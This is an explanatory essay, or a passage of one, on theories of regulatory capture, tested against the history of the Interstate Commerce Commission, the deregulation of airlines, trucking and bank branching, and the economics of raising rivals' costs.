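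Bullock's simulation also shows how expensive such a contest can be. In the main case, farmers gain $34.55 from the subsidy but spend $50.15 on politics, while consumers and taxpayers lose $41.93 and spend another $41.27. Both sides would have been better off if neither had lobbied, but neither could safely stop alone. The figures are illustrative rather than measurements of a real lobby, since they depend on Bullock's assumptions about how much influence spending buys.

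In Becker's model, self-interested groups also have a reason to support useful regulation. A rule that corrects a market failure creates gains, so it should meet less resistance than one that moves money around wastefully. Becker argued that competition for political favours could explain both why governments correct market failures and why they help the powerful.

Governments often choose wasteful ways to help farmers. In *Inefficient Redistribution*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson suggest that farmers may prefer a price subsidy because it keeps people in farming and attracts newcomers, which preserves farmers' numbers and hence their political power. Stigler's oil refiners had the opposite concern, since every newcomer would take a share of their subsidy. Whether an industry welcomes new members may depend on whether its power comes from votes or from being small and easy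 to organize.

### Do regulators have interests of their own?

In a comment on Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, Hirshleifer (1976) objected that regulators have interests of their own. Peltzman had deliberately set these aside by assuming that competition for a regulator's job was strong enough to make whoever held it pursue political support.

The assumption matters most for officials who are hard to remove. In the numerical example, a regulator who could lose 100 units of support and stay in office could choose any price between 30 and 50. The industry's profit would then be anywhere from 700 to 1,500, depending on whether the regulator wanted a quiet life, a larger budget or to advance a cause. To predict the price, a researcher would have to know the regulator's job security and goals, as well as the strength of each interest group.

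### Could any result count against the model?

The numerical example also shows how easily the model can fit the facts. When opposition is 40 times the price, the best price is 40. As that multiplier falls from 80 to 0, the best price rises from 20 to 60, so some multiplier fits every price in that range. A researcher who sees a price of 50 and infers a multiplier of 20 from it has not tested the model, because any other price in the range could have been explained the same way.

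Noll warned against this circular reasoning, and Joskow and Noll found it in tests of interest-group theories generally. They suggested that measuring each group's influence in advance could also help explain why some industries are unregulated.

Peltzman's partial answer was that a researcher could take each group's political power as given and still predict how regulation would respond to a change in costs or demand. Economists rarely know why people prefer tea to coffee, but they can predict what happens when the price of coffee rises. Predictions of this kind can fail, as the prediction about airlines had by 1974.

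These predictions are less firm than they look, because the predicted effect on prices can strengthen, weaken or reverse if consumers become more or less sensitive to prices as demand grows. Goldberg (1982), in *Peltzman on regulation and politics*, doubted that tools designed for markets could be applied to politics without becoming almost unrecognizable.

Peltzman described his own article as nearly devoid of tests. One of the few he tried was whether regulation makes share prices steadier, as it should if regulators cushion firms against changes in costs and demand. Railroad shares were 1.16 times as volatile as industrial shares before federal regulation began in 1887 and 0.85 times as volatile afterwards. Utility shares also showed the predicted change, but none of the changes was statistically significant. Among firms already regulated, utilities had some of the least risky shares and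 airlines some of the riskiest.

Keeler (1984), in *Theories of regulation and the deregulation movement*, extended the model to industries where an unregulated market would work badly, and found that a regulator seeking support could then make the economy more efficient. This brings the theory closer to the public-interest view, but also makes it compatible with even more outcomes, and Keeler acknowledged that the extended model might be impossible to reject. He suggested testing whether reforms to reduce waste become more likely as regulation becomes more wasteful, though he had not proved that the model implied they would.

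## Did the railroads want the Interstate Commerce Commission?

Railroads were the first American industry to be federally regulated. Historians long believed that Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to protect farmers and merchants from the railroads. In the 1960s, several scholars argued that the railroads themselves had wanted a federal regulator to hold their cartels together. Stigler's theory seemed to explain why, and the commission became a standard example of capture.

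### Why shippers and railroads both complained

A railroad has to pay for its track and its debts however little it carries. Suppose one spends $900 a day on these fixed costs and another $10 on each carload. It carries 100 carloads a day between Chicago and New York, where other lines compete, and 40 from farm towns that no other line serves. If it charged every carload the same rate, it would need about $16.43 to cover its costs. But any rate above $10 is better than turning a carload away, so competition might push the Chicago rate down to $12. The farm towns, without competition, pay $30 for a shorter trip. The Chicago traffic then contributes $200 a day toward the fixed costs, and the farm traffic $800.

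Monopoly was one reason for such differences, and the structure of costs was another. The economist Frank Taussig applied an idea of John Stuart Mill's to railroads: when several services share a fixed cost, the customers most sensitive to price contribute least to it (Cato Institute, 2015).

The railroads tried to stop price wars by forming pools, cartels that divided traffic or revenue among their members in fixed shares, so a member that cut its rates to win business would have to give up the extra revenue. But courts would not enforce these agreements, and members cheated by secretly refunding part of the published rate to large shippers. These rebates angered small shippers, who paid the full rate. *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast, 1987) describes most long-haul cartels as only partly successful, citing the economists Robert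 Porter and Thomas Ulen on how often and how widely rates swung.

State legislatures acted first, under pressure from the farmers' organizations known as the Grange. The Supreme Court upheld their laws in 1877, but in October 1886, in the *Wabash* case, it ruled that states could not regulate rates on journeys that crossed state lines.

### What the 1887 Act did

Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act about three months later. vLex's *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)* counts more than 150 earlier bills over nearly twenty years. The text, reproduced in the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*, had four main parts:

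- **Rates.** All charges had to be "reasonable and just". Railroads had to publish their rates, charge exactly what they published, and give ten days' notice of increases.
- **Rebates.** Railroads could not give one shipper a better deal than another for the same service.
- **Short hauls.** A railroad could not charge more for a shorter trip than for a longer one over the same line in the same direction, if the circumstances were "substantially similar". The commission could grant exceptions.
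- **Pools.** The Act banned them outright and treated each day of a pool as a separate offence.

The president appointed five commissioners, none of whom could work for a railroad or own its shares or bonds. They could investigate railroads and condemn an unreasonable rate, but the Act did not give them the power to set a new one.

### The case that the railroads wanted it

Kolko (2015) argued in *Railroads and Regulations, 1877-1916*, first published in 1965, that the railroads encouraged federal regulation because they could not solve their economic problems alone. Pools had failed to keep rates and profits steady, so the industry turned to the federal government. Kolko thought the railroads had done more to bring about regulation than the farmers and shippers who usually got the credit.

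Economists made similar arguments. Paul MacAvoy studied cartels on the main lines between Chicago and the East Coast, and took the higher and steadier long-haul rates after 1887 as a sign that regulation had strengthened those cartels. George Hilton examined the law itself in *The Consistency of the Interstate Commerce Act* (1966). Crandall's *Economic Rents as a Barrier to Deregulation* (1986) treated it as settled that the railroads had won partial government enforcement of their cartels, citing Kolko and Hilton.

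Parts of the Act could help a cartel. It required railroads to publish their rates, which makes cheating easier to detect, and it banned rebates, the usual way of cheating. But the Act allowed open price wars. A railroad had to wait ten days to raise a published rate but could cut one immediately if it posted the new one.

The ban on pools is much harder to reconcile with Kolko's argument, because an industry writing its own regulation would be very unlikely to make its preferred form of cartel a crime. Albert Fink, who had organized the largest pools, asked Congress to make them legal and enforceable. Even *The Progressive Era*, a history by the economist Murray Rothbard that largely follows Kolko, treats the ban as the railroads' main objection to the law.

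Harbeson (1967) defended the older view that regulation served the public. The historian Edward Purcell argued in the same year that the push for regulation came from many economic groups, rather than from farmers or businessmen as a class, and that each group felt threatened by the new national economy and wanted federal help for its own reasons. *The Trans-Missouri Case*, a history of a later antitrust ruling, similarly lists farmers, merchants and manufacturers among the advocates of the Interstate Commerce Act, along with some railroads tired of cut-throat competition.

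### A bargain between two chambers

In *Regulation and the theory of legislative choice*, Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1989) explained the Act as a compromise between railroads and short-haul shippers. In their account, short-haul shippers had more influence in the House, where John Reagan of Texas wanted strict rules that shippers could enforce in court. Railroads had more influence in the Senate, which backed Shelby Cullom's milder bill and its commission. The two sides had to compromise because neither chamber could pass a law alone. The table compares what each group wanted, according to their model, with what Congress enacted.

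| | Railroads | Short-haul shippers | Long-haul shippers | The 1887 Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pools | For | Against | Against | Banned |
| Short-haul rule | Against | For | Against | Included, with exceptions |
| Enforcement | Commission | Courts | Courts | Mainly the commission |

The railroads got the enforcer they wanted but lost on the other two questions. This outcome looks more like Peltzman's model, in which a politician divides benefits between groups, than Stigler's.

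Gilligan and colleagues tested the model on two House votes. On 30 July 1886 the House chose Reagan's bill over Cullom's by 134 to 104, and in January 1887 it passed the final compromise. They tried to predict each representative's vote from local economic conditions, including the amount of railroad capital, the return it earned and the value of farmland.

In *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation*, Poole and Rosenthal (1993) replied that general political outlook predicted the votes better. They placed each representative on two scales, using votes on every subject throughout that person's career. A typical three-term member had about 900 chances to vote. One scale ran from the South, then the region most hostile to large corporations, to the business-friendly Northeast. The other broadly separated farming areas from cities. The table gives the percentage of votes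 that each method classified correctly.

| | Substitute Cullom's bill, 27 July 1886 | Reagan's bill or Cullom's, 30 July 1886 | Consider the compromise, 17 January 1887 | Final passage, 21 January 1887 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the majority side | 55 | 56 | 55 | 83 |
| Local economic conditions | 73 | 81 | 77 | 82 |
| General political outlook | 94 | 92 | 91 | 84 |
| Both | 94 | 96 | 90 | 84 |

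Outlook was clearly the better predictor in the three close votes. On final passage, so many members voted yes that neither predictor did much better than guessing. To check whether the railroad votes had shaped their scales, Poole and Rosenthal recalculated the main one from 161 earlier votes, only four of which concerned the railroad bill. The results hardly changed.

The comparison is weaker evidence against economic explanations than it looks. A political outlook can reflect economic interests, and representatives trade support on one issue for support on another. The economic variables were also much cruder, as Poole and Rosenthal acknowledge, because they measured whole states rather than districts.

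The regional voting pattern is informative whichever method is better. Members from the former Confederate states voted 57 to 4 for Reagan's bill, while only 5% of New Englanders supported it. Northern investors increasingly controlled Southern railroads, so lower rates would have moved money from the North to the South. Kolko said little about this Southern support, even though he considered the South's pool the only successful one of the preceding decade. Southern shippers may have disliked pools more because they had dealt with one that worked.

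Representatives from states where railroads had more capital and earned higher returns were less likely to vote for the final bill. If the industry had designed the bill, its influence should have made them more likely to support it. In Connecticut and Rhode Island, where returns were exceptionally high, the estimated chance of a yes vote was below one-half.

Noneconomic interests mattered too. *Congress and Railroad Regulation* (Poole and Rosenthal 1994) describes how Republicans nearly killed an earlier House bill in 1884 by proposing to ban racial discrimination on trains, which divided the bill's supporters.

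### What investors expected

Share prices give a different kind of evidence, since investors had reason to work out how the law would affect railroad profits. Prager (1989), in *Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation*, found that railroad shares rose significantly when the Act passed. They fell in the 1890s when court decisions severely restricted the commission's powers. Prager concluded that the railroads had welcomed regulation as a way to enforce cartel-like agreements.

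In their 1987 working paper, Gilligan and colleagues used monthly share returns from 1884 to 1888 to compare five groups of railroads with a group of coal companies, customers that depended heavily on short hauls. After allowing for movements in the wider market and the economy, they looked for unusual gains in October and November 1886, around the *Wabash* ruling, and in April and May 1887, when the new commission began interpreting the short-haul rule. The table adds the gains from the two periods together.

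| Group | Unusual gain in share value |
|---|---|
| Coal companies | 15.8% |
| Southern railroads | 13.1% |
| Main lines from Chicago to the East Coast | 11.0% |
| Western railroads | 4.6% |
| Railroads with mostly short-haul traffic | 4.1% |
| Iowa railroads | 2.3% |

Only the first three were statistically distinguishable from zero. By a rough calculation, the railroads' gains implied $461 million in additional future profits.

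According to Gilligan and colleagues, a rule against overcharging could help both the railroads and the customers they had overcharged because it linked the two rates. In the earlier example, a railroad that cut its Chicago rate could then charge the farm towns no more than the new rate, so it would have less reason to start a price war.

Suppose every line settles on a rate of $22 for both kinds of traffic. The railroad's long-haul business falls from 100 carloads to 80, but its local business grows from 40 to 56. After carrying costs of $10 a carload, the railroad has $1,632 a day left, up from $1,000. The farm towns save $8 a carload, and long-haul shippers pay $10 more. If competition instead holds the common rate to $14, with 96 long-haul carloads and 72 local ones, the railroad has only $672 a day left and cannot pay its fixed costs. The rule helps railroads only if it weakens long-haul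 competition enough.

Short-haul rates fell after 1887 and long-haul rates rose moderately, as this explanation requires. However, Ulen suggested that strong demand could have raised long-haul rates by making the private cartels easier to maintain, and Richard Zerbe questioned the statistics behind the cartel view.

Prager's interpretation implies that railroads with weak cartels had the most to gain from government help. Gilligan and colleagues found no sign of this. The Southern railroads, which had the most successful cartel, also gained the most. But a comparison of only five groups of railroads is weak evidence against the cartel view.

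Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast's own evidence was soon inconsistent with their explanation as well, which was that the short-haul rule was an important source of the railroads' gains. When they published the study in a journal in 1990, they reported that the commission's early interpretations of the rule had reduced some of those gains. They still thought that the Act had served several interests.

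Share prices are also an imprecise way to measure the effects of regulation. Binder (1985), in *Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data*, examined twenty major regulatory changes since 1887 and found that stock price tests had surprisingly little ability to detect their effects, usually because investors had anticipated the announcements. *Wabash* is also hard to interpret because it freed railroads from state controls on interstate traffic, so their shares might have risen even if investors expected nothing good from Congress. Poole and Rosenthal believe that Congress was going to pass some railroad law anyway, in which case investors learned less about federal regulation from the ruling than Gilligan and colleagues assumed.

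Even if investors expected the Act to raise profits, that would not show that the railroads had asked for it. They could have opposed a law that turned out better for them than they feared, or preferred it to a harsher bill. The ban on pools and the votes in the House are better evidence about the law's origin, and they are consistent with a bargain in which the railroads were one of several parties.

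### Olney's advice to a railroad president

The most famous evidence for early capture is a letter that Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who would soon become attorney general, wrote to the railroad president Charles Perkins in December 1892. Olney advised Perkins not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision of the railroads, but that this supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He predicted that as the commission aged, it would increasingly adopt the railroads' point of view and become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people".

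Marver Bernstein and Samuel Huntington both drew on Olney's letter in their early accounts of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter shows only what one potentially interested observer predicted. It doesn't show that the commission had begun to favour the railroads, or that it later did so for the reasons Olney gave.

The letter also fits poorly with the claim that the railroads had created the commission. Olney had to argue against repeal five years after the law passed. He valued the commission because the courts had left it too weak to do much harm and it was still visible enough to discourage stricter laws. A commission that enforced a cartel would have needed real power, and Prager found that investors sold railroad shares when the courts weakened the commission further.

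### From opponents to supporters

*The Marasmus of the ICC* (Huntington, 1952) traces the commission's political support over its first 65 years. "Marasmus" is a medical term for wasting away. According to Huntington, until the First World War the commission relied on farmers, shippers and the public for support, and its main opponents were the railroads and the courts.

The Supreme Court weakened the commission most in 1897. It ruled in one case that the commission could not set future rates. In another, it ruled that competition at the more distant point could justify a higher charge for the shorter trip, which left little of the short-haul rule. The Court also applied the Sherman Act, the antitrust law of 1890, to rate agreements between railroads. After these rulings, the railroads were free of close supervision but still had no legal way to run a cartel.

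Congress then rebuilt the commission in stages, and the railroads' role varied. Many of them supported the Elkins Act of 1903, which punished shippers for accepting rebates as well as railroads for giving them. Large customers had been using their bargaining power to extract rebates, so the railroads had good reason to want a stricter ban. But farmers and shippers, with President Theodore Roosevelt's help, secured the Hepburn Act of 1906, which finally let the commission set maximum rates and barred railroads from owning the products they carried.

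Another law in 1910 let the commission suspend rate increases before they took effect, and it soon refused some large ones. The historian Albro Martin argued in *Enterprise Denied* (1971) that these refusals left the railroads short of capital as their costs rose. Economists still dispute how much harm this did, but an agency that existed to protect railroad profits would not have refused those increases.

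In the Transportation Act of 1920, Congress told the commission to set rates that would give the railroads as a whole a "fair return" on the value of their capital. The commission could now fix minimum as well as maximum rates, and could approve pools. These powers let it stop price wars, which the railroads had used pools to do until Congress outlawed pooling in 1887. But the law also required the most profitable railroads to give up some of their earnings to help weaker ones.

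In 1935 Congress extended the commission's authority to trucking, the railroads' fastest-growing competitor. States were already limiting the loads trucks could carry. Huntington credited railroad support with helping the commission gain power over other carriers and resist control by the president.

By then the railroads were praising the Interstate Commerce Commission lavishly. Their trade association called it "eminently qualified" to handle transport, and a lawyer for a regulated interest wrote a book to show how well it had done its duty. Huntington thought the railroads' support had become a weakness, because the commission depended on an industry that was losing traffic to trucks and aircraft. The Supreme Court sided with the commission in about 93% of its cases from 1936 to 1940, but in only 74% from 1946 to 1950.

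Huntington argues that the Commission changed allies because an agency needs political support to keep its powers and budget. After the war, the worst abuses had ended and shippers lost interest, while farmers had less political influence in an increasingly urban country. The railroads had come to accept regulation and were the obvious replacement. This explanation doesn't require the railroads to have planned the change.

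This is a plausible account of how an agency drifts towards the industry it regulates, but praise from the railroads is weak evidence of capture on Carpenter and Moss's definition. It shows that the railroads were satisfied, and a competent and fair commission could also have satisfied them. They did not always get their way either, since Peltzman noted that the commission made them keep more capacity than they needed. The evidence that the railroads benefited from the laws of 1920 and 1935 is much stronger than the evidence that they wrote the law of 1887. To call the later commission captured, a historian would still have to show that the railroads' own efforts, rather than the political changes Huntington described, had turned it away from the public interest.

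## Why were airlines, trucking and finance deregulated?

By 1976, Stigler and Peltzman had given economists a persuasive account of why industries obtain regulation that protects them from competition. Within four years, Congress had removed much of that protection from airlines and trucking, although most airlines initially objected and the main trucking association fought the change to the end. The theory that industries acquire regulation and agencies run it for their benefit does not easily explain why these industries lost it.

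### What governments dismantled

The Civil Aeronautics Board began controlling American airlines' fares and routes in 1938. Robson, who chaired the board from 1975 to 1977, recalls in *Airline Deregulation* that it once took eight years to let Continental Airlines fly between San Diego and Denver. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 relaxed the controls on fares and entry and provided for the board's abolition by 1985 (Langlois 2021, *An Elephants' Graveyard*).

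A new trucking company needed a certificate from the Interstate Commerce Commission, which almost always refused if an existing company objected. Certificates also specified routes narrowly. According to Econlib, a company that held rights from Cleveland to Buffalo and bought rights from Buffalo to Pittsburgh had to send freight from Cleveland to Pittsburgh through Buffalo, a long detour. From 1948, truckers could agree on rates with each other without breaking the antitrust laws. The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 made certificates much easier to get, removed most limits on routes and goods, and let truckers change their rates by up to 15% without challenge.

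Federal law capped the interest that banks could pay depositors, and a 1980 law began to phase out the caps. State laws restricted where banks could open branches, and some states allowed no branches at all. Jayaratne and Strahan, in *The Benefits of Branching Deregulation*, count only fourteen states that permitted statewide branching in 1975. Nearly all the others relaxed their rules over the next two decades, and in 1994 Congress removed the remaining barriers to banking across state lines.

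### Who collected the rents?

The board had no authority over flights within a single state, which allowed a comparison of fares with and without its control. At one point in the 1970s, a ticket from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost $22.50 under California's rules, while the board's fare for the same flight was $44. Keeler had estimated in 1972 that fares would be lower without regulation. The GAO, Congress's auditor, reviewed that study in *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible in the United States* and agreed that fares could fall.

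*What caused airline deregulation* reports that, despite high fares, interstate airlines were earning lower returns than manufacturers by the early 1970s, while airlines that flew only within one state charged less and earned more.

Suppose a flight costs $6,000 to run and has 100 seats. With 75 passengers, it breaks even at a fare of $80. If the board sets the fare at $120, the airline makes a profit of $3,000 on those 75 passengers. Airlines cannot cut the fare to attract more passengers, so they add flights. This continues until the average plane carries only 50 people and the $120 fare just covers the cost. Passengers then pay an extra $40, but the airline keeps none of it as profit. Economists call this rent dissipation. According to Langlois, planes under regulation flew about half full on average, and some Boeing 747s had piano lounges.

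Truckers kept more of their rents, as the market in certificates shows. Nobody would pay for a certificate without expecting to earn more than a normal profit from it. A 1974 report by the truckers' own association, quoted in a Cato Institute article, put the price of these operating rights at 15% to 20% of the yearly revenue they produced. After 1980 their value fell to almost nothing. Freight rates are also evidence of these rents. According to Econlib, truckers charged nearly 50% more to carry cooked poultry, which the commission regulated, than fresh poultry, which it did not.

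*The Incidence of Regulatory Rents in the Motor Carrier Industry* (Rose, 1985) used share prices to test whether owners had received any of this money. News of deregulation reduced expected profits by 8% to 19% of the firms' total value, so owners had received at least some of it. Drivers had received a large share. *Labor Rent Sharing and Regulation* (Rose, 1987) found that the gap between union and nonunion wages fell from 50% to less than 30% after deregulation, which cost union drivers between $950 million and $1.6 billion a year. Crandall estimated that owners lost only about $400 million to consumers in trucking, and a negligible amount in airlines.

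The drivers' losses were probably greatest in full-truckload freight, where most of the new competitors entered. *An Economic Assessment of Surface Freight Transportation Deregulation* (Rose, 1988) found that nonunion firms paid 25% to 35% less than union firms, and that wages made up 60% of operating costs.

### Did regulation use up its own rents?

Peltzman (1989), in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, reexamined the theory in light of these reforms. If regulation dissipates the rents it creates, an industry has less and less reason to defend it, and the coalition behind it can collapse.

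Airlines fit this explanation fairly well. They had little profit to protect, and a few of them, notably United, thought they could do better without the board. Railroads fit it even better. They had praised the Interstate Commerce Commission lavishly in the 1940s, but their return on shareholders' equity averaged 2.2% a year from 1970 to 1975. Rose describes their vigorous support for the 1980 law that freed most of their rates.

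Trucking does not fit this pattern, because certificates remained valuable until the commission began to give them out freely, and both the owners and the Teamsters, the drivers' union, fought the reform. A trucker who had paid $500,000 for a certificate might have earned only a normal return on the whole investment, but still stood to lose the $500,000. Keeler thought it would be hard to explain with a pure capture theory why Congress deregulated trucking.

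Crandall makes a related argument by comparing industries that Congress deregulated with those it did not. Congress deregulated industries where owners' rents were small. It kept television broadcasting regulated, where the government had created a shortage of channels and the resulting rents were worth more than the cost of replacing the industry's physical assets. It also strengthened the merchant shipping cartel. Because the comparison includes industries that kept their protection, it is a better test than a list of successful reforms.

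But the argument works for trucking only if it ignores drivers' rents. The commission had predicted that deregulation would cut truckers' wages by 21% in five years, and Congress passed the law anyway. Crandall attributes this to the declining power of unions and the Teamsters' poor standing within the union movement. That is plausible, but almost any defeat would fit the theory if a group's rents can be discounted after it has lost.

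### Economists, senators and commissioners

The political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk gave more weight to ideas. According to Crandall, they stressed the role of economists and their research in promoting deregulation. Stephen Breyer, a law professor who later joined the Supreme Court, similarly credited public-spirited legislators and their staff with showing that regulation did not match the public interest.

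Breyer had seen this as counsel to a Senate subcommittee led by Edward Kennedy. Kennedy's airline hearings drew wide publicity, and one of the hardest questions for the board and the airlines was why flights within California and Texas were so cheap. Inflation was high, so politicians had good reason to support anything that promised lower prices. By the time Kennedy, Casey and colleagues (1977) debated the airline bill, Kennedy could claim some industry support too.

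Presidents Ford and Carter also appointed pro-competition members to both agencies. While the Interstate Commerce Commission protected truckers, they only had to block new laws. Once it began to let in competitors, they needed Congress to pass a law to stop it, and Carter threatened to veto any bill that did too little to deregulate. According to Econlib, this was probably the most important reason for the 1980 Act, which confirmed some of the commission's reforms and limited others.

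Ideas alone cannot explain the timing of deregulation. Economists had criticized trucking regulation since 1935, and President Kennedy had asked Congress to reduce it in 1962. Crandall also points out that Congress greatly expanded safety and environmental regulation during the 1970s, so it had not turned against regulation in general. This objection is weaker than it seems, because an economist can consistently oppose price controls in a competitive industry and support limits on pollution.

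The scattered public had help in defeating the truckers. Rose's list of reform's supporters includes large customers such as Sears, DuPont and Lever Brothers, which wanted cheaper freight, along with small businesses and independent drivers whom the commission had kept out. The truckers' association was also divided, because companies that ran their own trucks welcomed looser rules.

Keeler combined interests with efficiency by suggesting that reform becomes more likely as regulation grows more wasteful. Keeler also cited Michael Levine's argument that voters ignore small losses until they discover that regulation is costing them a great deal. For railroads, airlines and telephones, Keeler suggested that regulation once served a purpose because large networks were cheaper to run, but that it stopped serving that purpose as demand grew.

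The ceilings on bank interest show how rising costs can force a change in regulation. Suppose a household has $1,000 in a bank that may pay no more than 5%. If the market rate is 6%, the household loses $10 a year and may not bother to move its money. At 15%, it loses $100. The ceilings had spared banks from competing for deposits, but when interest rates rose sharply after 1979, savers withdrew so much money that regulators let savings institutions offer accounts at market rates. By then both savers and many banks stood to gain from reform, so this case does not help distinguish the public-interest view from the private-interest one.

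### Why some states freed their banks sooner

Branching laws allow a better test because states changed them at different times. In *What Drives Deregulation?*, Kroszner and Strahan studied the 39 states that still restricted branching in 1970. They estimated each state's hazard rate, which is the chance that a state that still had restrictions would deregulate in a given year. By 1992, all but three of the 39 had deregulated, and the average wait was about 16 years.

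Small banks gained most from the restrictions, which stopped larger and more efficient rivals from opening nearby. States with strong small banks should have deregulated late if interest groups determine policy, but early if legislators pursue the public interest, because those states had the most inefficiency to remove. The two views also lead to opposite predictions about insurance companies, which feared competition in states where banks could sell insurance.

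The table gives the change in the wait associated with an increase of one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, in each condition.

| Condition | Estimated effect | Private-interest prediction | Public-interest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small banks hold a larger share of bank assets | 4.7 years later | Later | Earlier |
| Insurance industry is larger, where banks may sell insurance | 3.5 years later | Later | Earlier |
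| Small banks have more capital relative to large ones | 2.4 years later | Later | Later |
| Small firms, which depend on banks for credit, are more common | About 3 years earlier | Earlier | Earlier |

The first two rows support the private-interest view. The insurance result is not statistically significant once the estimates allow for regional differences, but the result for small banks holds. High interest rates on loans had no clear effect, although they should have hastened reform if legislators were trying to help borrowers. Greater Democratic control delayed reform by about two years.

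Voting in Congress reflected the same interests. In November 1991 the House voted 210 to 208 for an amendment to add interstate branching to a banking bill, which later failed. Members from states with strong small banks were less likely to vote for the amendment.

Kroszner and Strahan attribute the start of reform in the 1970s to new technology and new competitors. Cash machines and money-market funds made local banking monopolies less valuable. The funds, which let savers earn market rates outside a bank, grew from $4 billion in 1975 to $242 billion in 1985. Credit scoring also helped large banks lend to borrowers whom only a local banker had previously known. These changes gave small banks less reason to fight deregulation and large banks more reason to seek it. Kroszner and Strahan acknowledge that a general shift in opinion against regulation could also explain why more states deregulated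 over time.

This is much stronger evidence than Stigler's truck regressions, because it measures each group's strength before the outcome and tests predictions on which the theories disagree. But it is still a correlation. States with many small banks may also have had many voters who distrusted big-city banks, and legislators who kept the restrictions may have been representing those voters.

The role of small firms is also uncertain. Kroszner and Strahan assumed that small firms would benefit from branching and therefore support it. TCM Bank's *Bank branching deregulation harmed small businesses* describes a working paper in which John Lynch found that lending to small businesses fell by 5.4% after out-of-state banks entered local markets in the 1990s. Lynch studied a later reform, so both findings can be right, but small firms may have had less reason to welcome large banks than Kroszner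 and Strahan assumed.

### Was bank deregulation captured too?

Large banks wanted to expand, and financial companies were the biggest group of contributors to congressional campaigns. Capture can weaken rules as well as create them, so in principle small banks could have captured the old rules and large banks their repeal.

Most of the evidence on branching, however, suggests that the repeal helped the public. Kroszner and Strahan estimate that letting banks merge into statewide networks raised personal income growth by 1.3 percentage points a year and cut banks' operating costs by about 10%. Interest rates on loans also fell. If these estimates are roughly right, large banks moved policy towards the public interest while pursuing their own profit, so the repeal does not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. Lynch's result suggests that some borrowers lost, but not that the public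 as a whole did.

Mortgage regulation is a more plausible case of capture. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the institutions they supervised. Carpenter and Moss cite these rulings as an example of how agencies can erode regulation. They think deregulation by an agency is more likely to be capture than deregulation by a legislature, because voters have not approved it in repeated elections. A critic would still have to show that lenders brought about the rulings and that the agencies were not simply seeking uniform national rules.

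An interest-group theory can explain both a rule and its removal by saying that the stronger side won each time. Noll warned against circular reasoning of this kind, but Kroszner and Strahan's measures show that the explanation need not be circular. Capture is a narrower claim, because a researcher who says that an industry captured both the rule and its repeal has to judge both decisions by the same standard of the public interest and show that each moved policy away from it.

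### The case against the Civil Aeronautics Board

The Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest of the American cases to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof, and there is strong evidence that it failed the public. In *Airline Deregulation Is Working*, Kaplan and Graham, who were economists at the board, acknowledged that it had deliberately set fares above cost in many markets and had often awarded routes without considering which airline could serve them at the lowest cost. Langlois cites an estimate that fares in 2011 were 26% lower than they would have been under regulation.

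There is also good evidence that the board protected established airlines. In 1975 Federal Express, then a small delivery company, asked to fly five larger jets. The board, which had not approved a new cargo airline since 1956, refused. The company had to fly several small jets side by side on its busiest routes, which cost it about $12 million a year.

There is much less evidence that the airlines knowingly caused these policies. At Senate hearings in 1975, Donald Baker of the Justice Department blamed the board's broad discretion and said that regulatory agencies had generally "been influenced heavily by the people they were supposed to regulate". Baker was well informed, but he was arguing for a change in the law and did not link pressure from any airline to a specific decision. His testimony has the same weakness as Olney's letter about the railroads.

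The board may have kept out new airlines for reasons other than capture. Its members may have sincerely believed that competition would make air service unreliable. They may also have wanted to preserve cross-subsidies, since Robson recalls that the board set fares for short flights artificially low. The airlines' poor profits also count against the capture claim, although the airlines may just have wasted what the board gave them.

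Under Alfred Kahn, the economist whom Carter appointed to lead it, the board began to favour competition before Congress changed the law. This suggests that earlier members had protected airlines so heavily by choice, not because the law required it. It also shows that most airlines could not keep their protection once a president appointed people who disagreed with them. Their opposition to reform shows that they valued the board by the 1970s, but to prove capture a historian would need records of its earlier decisions, such as drafts that it changed after an airline objected.

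## How can a costly rule profit the firms that must obey it?

The Civil Aeronautics Board kept out new airlines by refusing to license them. A safety or pollution rule doesn't directly exclude anyone, and every firm that obeys it has to spend money. Some firms may still profit from the rule, because it can cost their competitors much more than it costs them. Economists call this raising rivals' costs.

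Suppose a new rule makes every manufacturer of a product run a testing laboratory, which costs $2 million a year whatever the firm's size. That is $2 a unit for a firm selling 1 million units and $20 a unit for one selling 100,000. Small firms that can't recover the $20 shut down, and the price rises by $5 because fewer units are on sale. If the large firm's sales stay the same, it takes in another $5 million a year and spends $2 million on the laboratory, so it gains $3 million. It can gain more by winning customers from the firms that closed.

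### When does the price rise enough?

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) gives the general condition. A firm gains if the rule raises the price the firm can get for its original output by more than the rule raises its average cost. In the example, any price rise above $2 is enough. If the price rose by only $1, the large firm would lose $1 million a year and should oppose the rule.

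Salop and Scheffman compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells cheaply to drive out competitors and hopes to recover its losses later. A large firm that cuts its price usually loses more money than its smaller victim. A costly rule can raise a firm's profits at once, even if no competitor closes, because firms with higher costs produce less.

The size of the price rise depends on the rest of the market. Suppose the rule raises the cost of making one more unit by *m* at the smaller firms, and the large firm keeps its output the same. Rearranged, Salop and Scheffman's formula for the price rise is

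*m* ÷ (1 + *e* ÷ (*s* × *r*))

Here *s* is the smaller firms' share of the market. The other two terms, *e* and *r*, are elasticities. When the price changes by 1%, the amount customers buy changes by *e* percent and the amount the smaller firms produce changes by *r* percent.

If *m* is $10, *e* is 0.5 and *r* is 2, the price rises by about $6.15 when the smaller firms have 40% of the market, but by only $1.67 when they have 5%. A large firm whose own average cost rises by $2 gains in the first case and loses in the second. So a firm that already has almost the whole market gains little from burdening its few competitors, unless the rule also deters new ones.

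*Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986) shows, in a more general model, that the competitors' profits can rise too if the price goes up enough. Society as a whole can also benefit if production moves from wasteful firms to an efficient one. A large firm's profit from a rule therefore doesn't show that anyone else was worse off.

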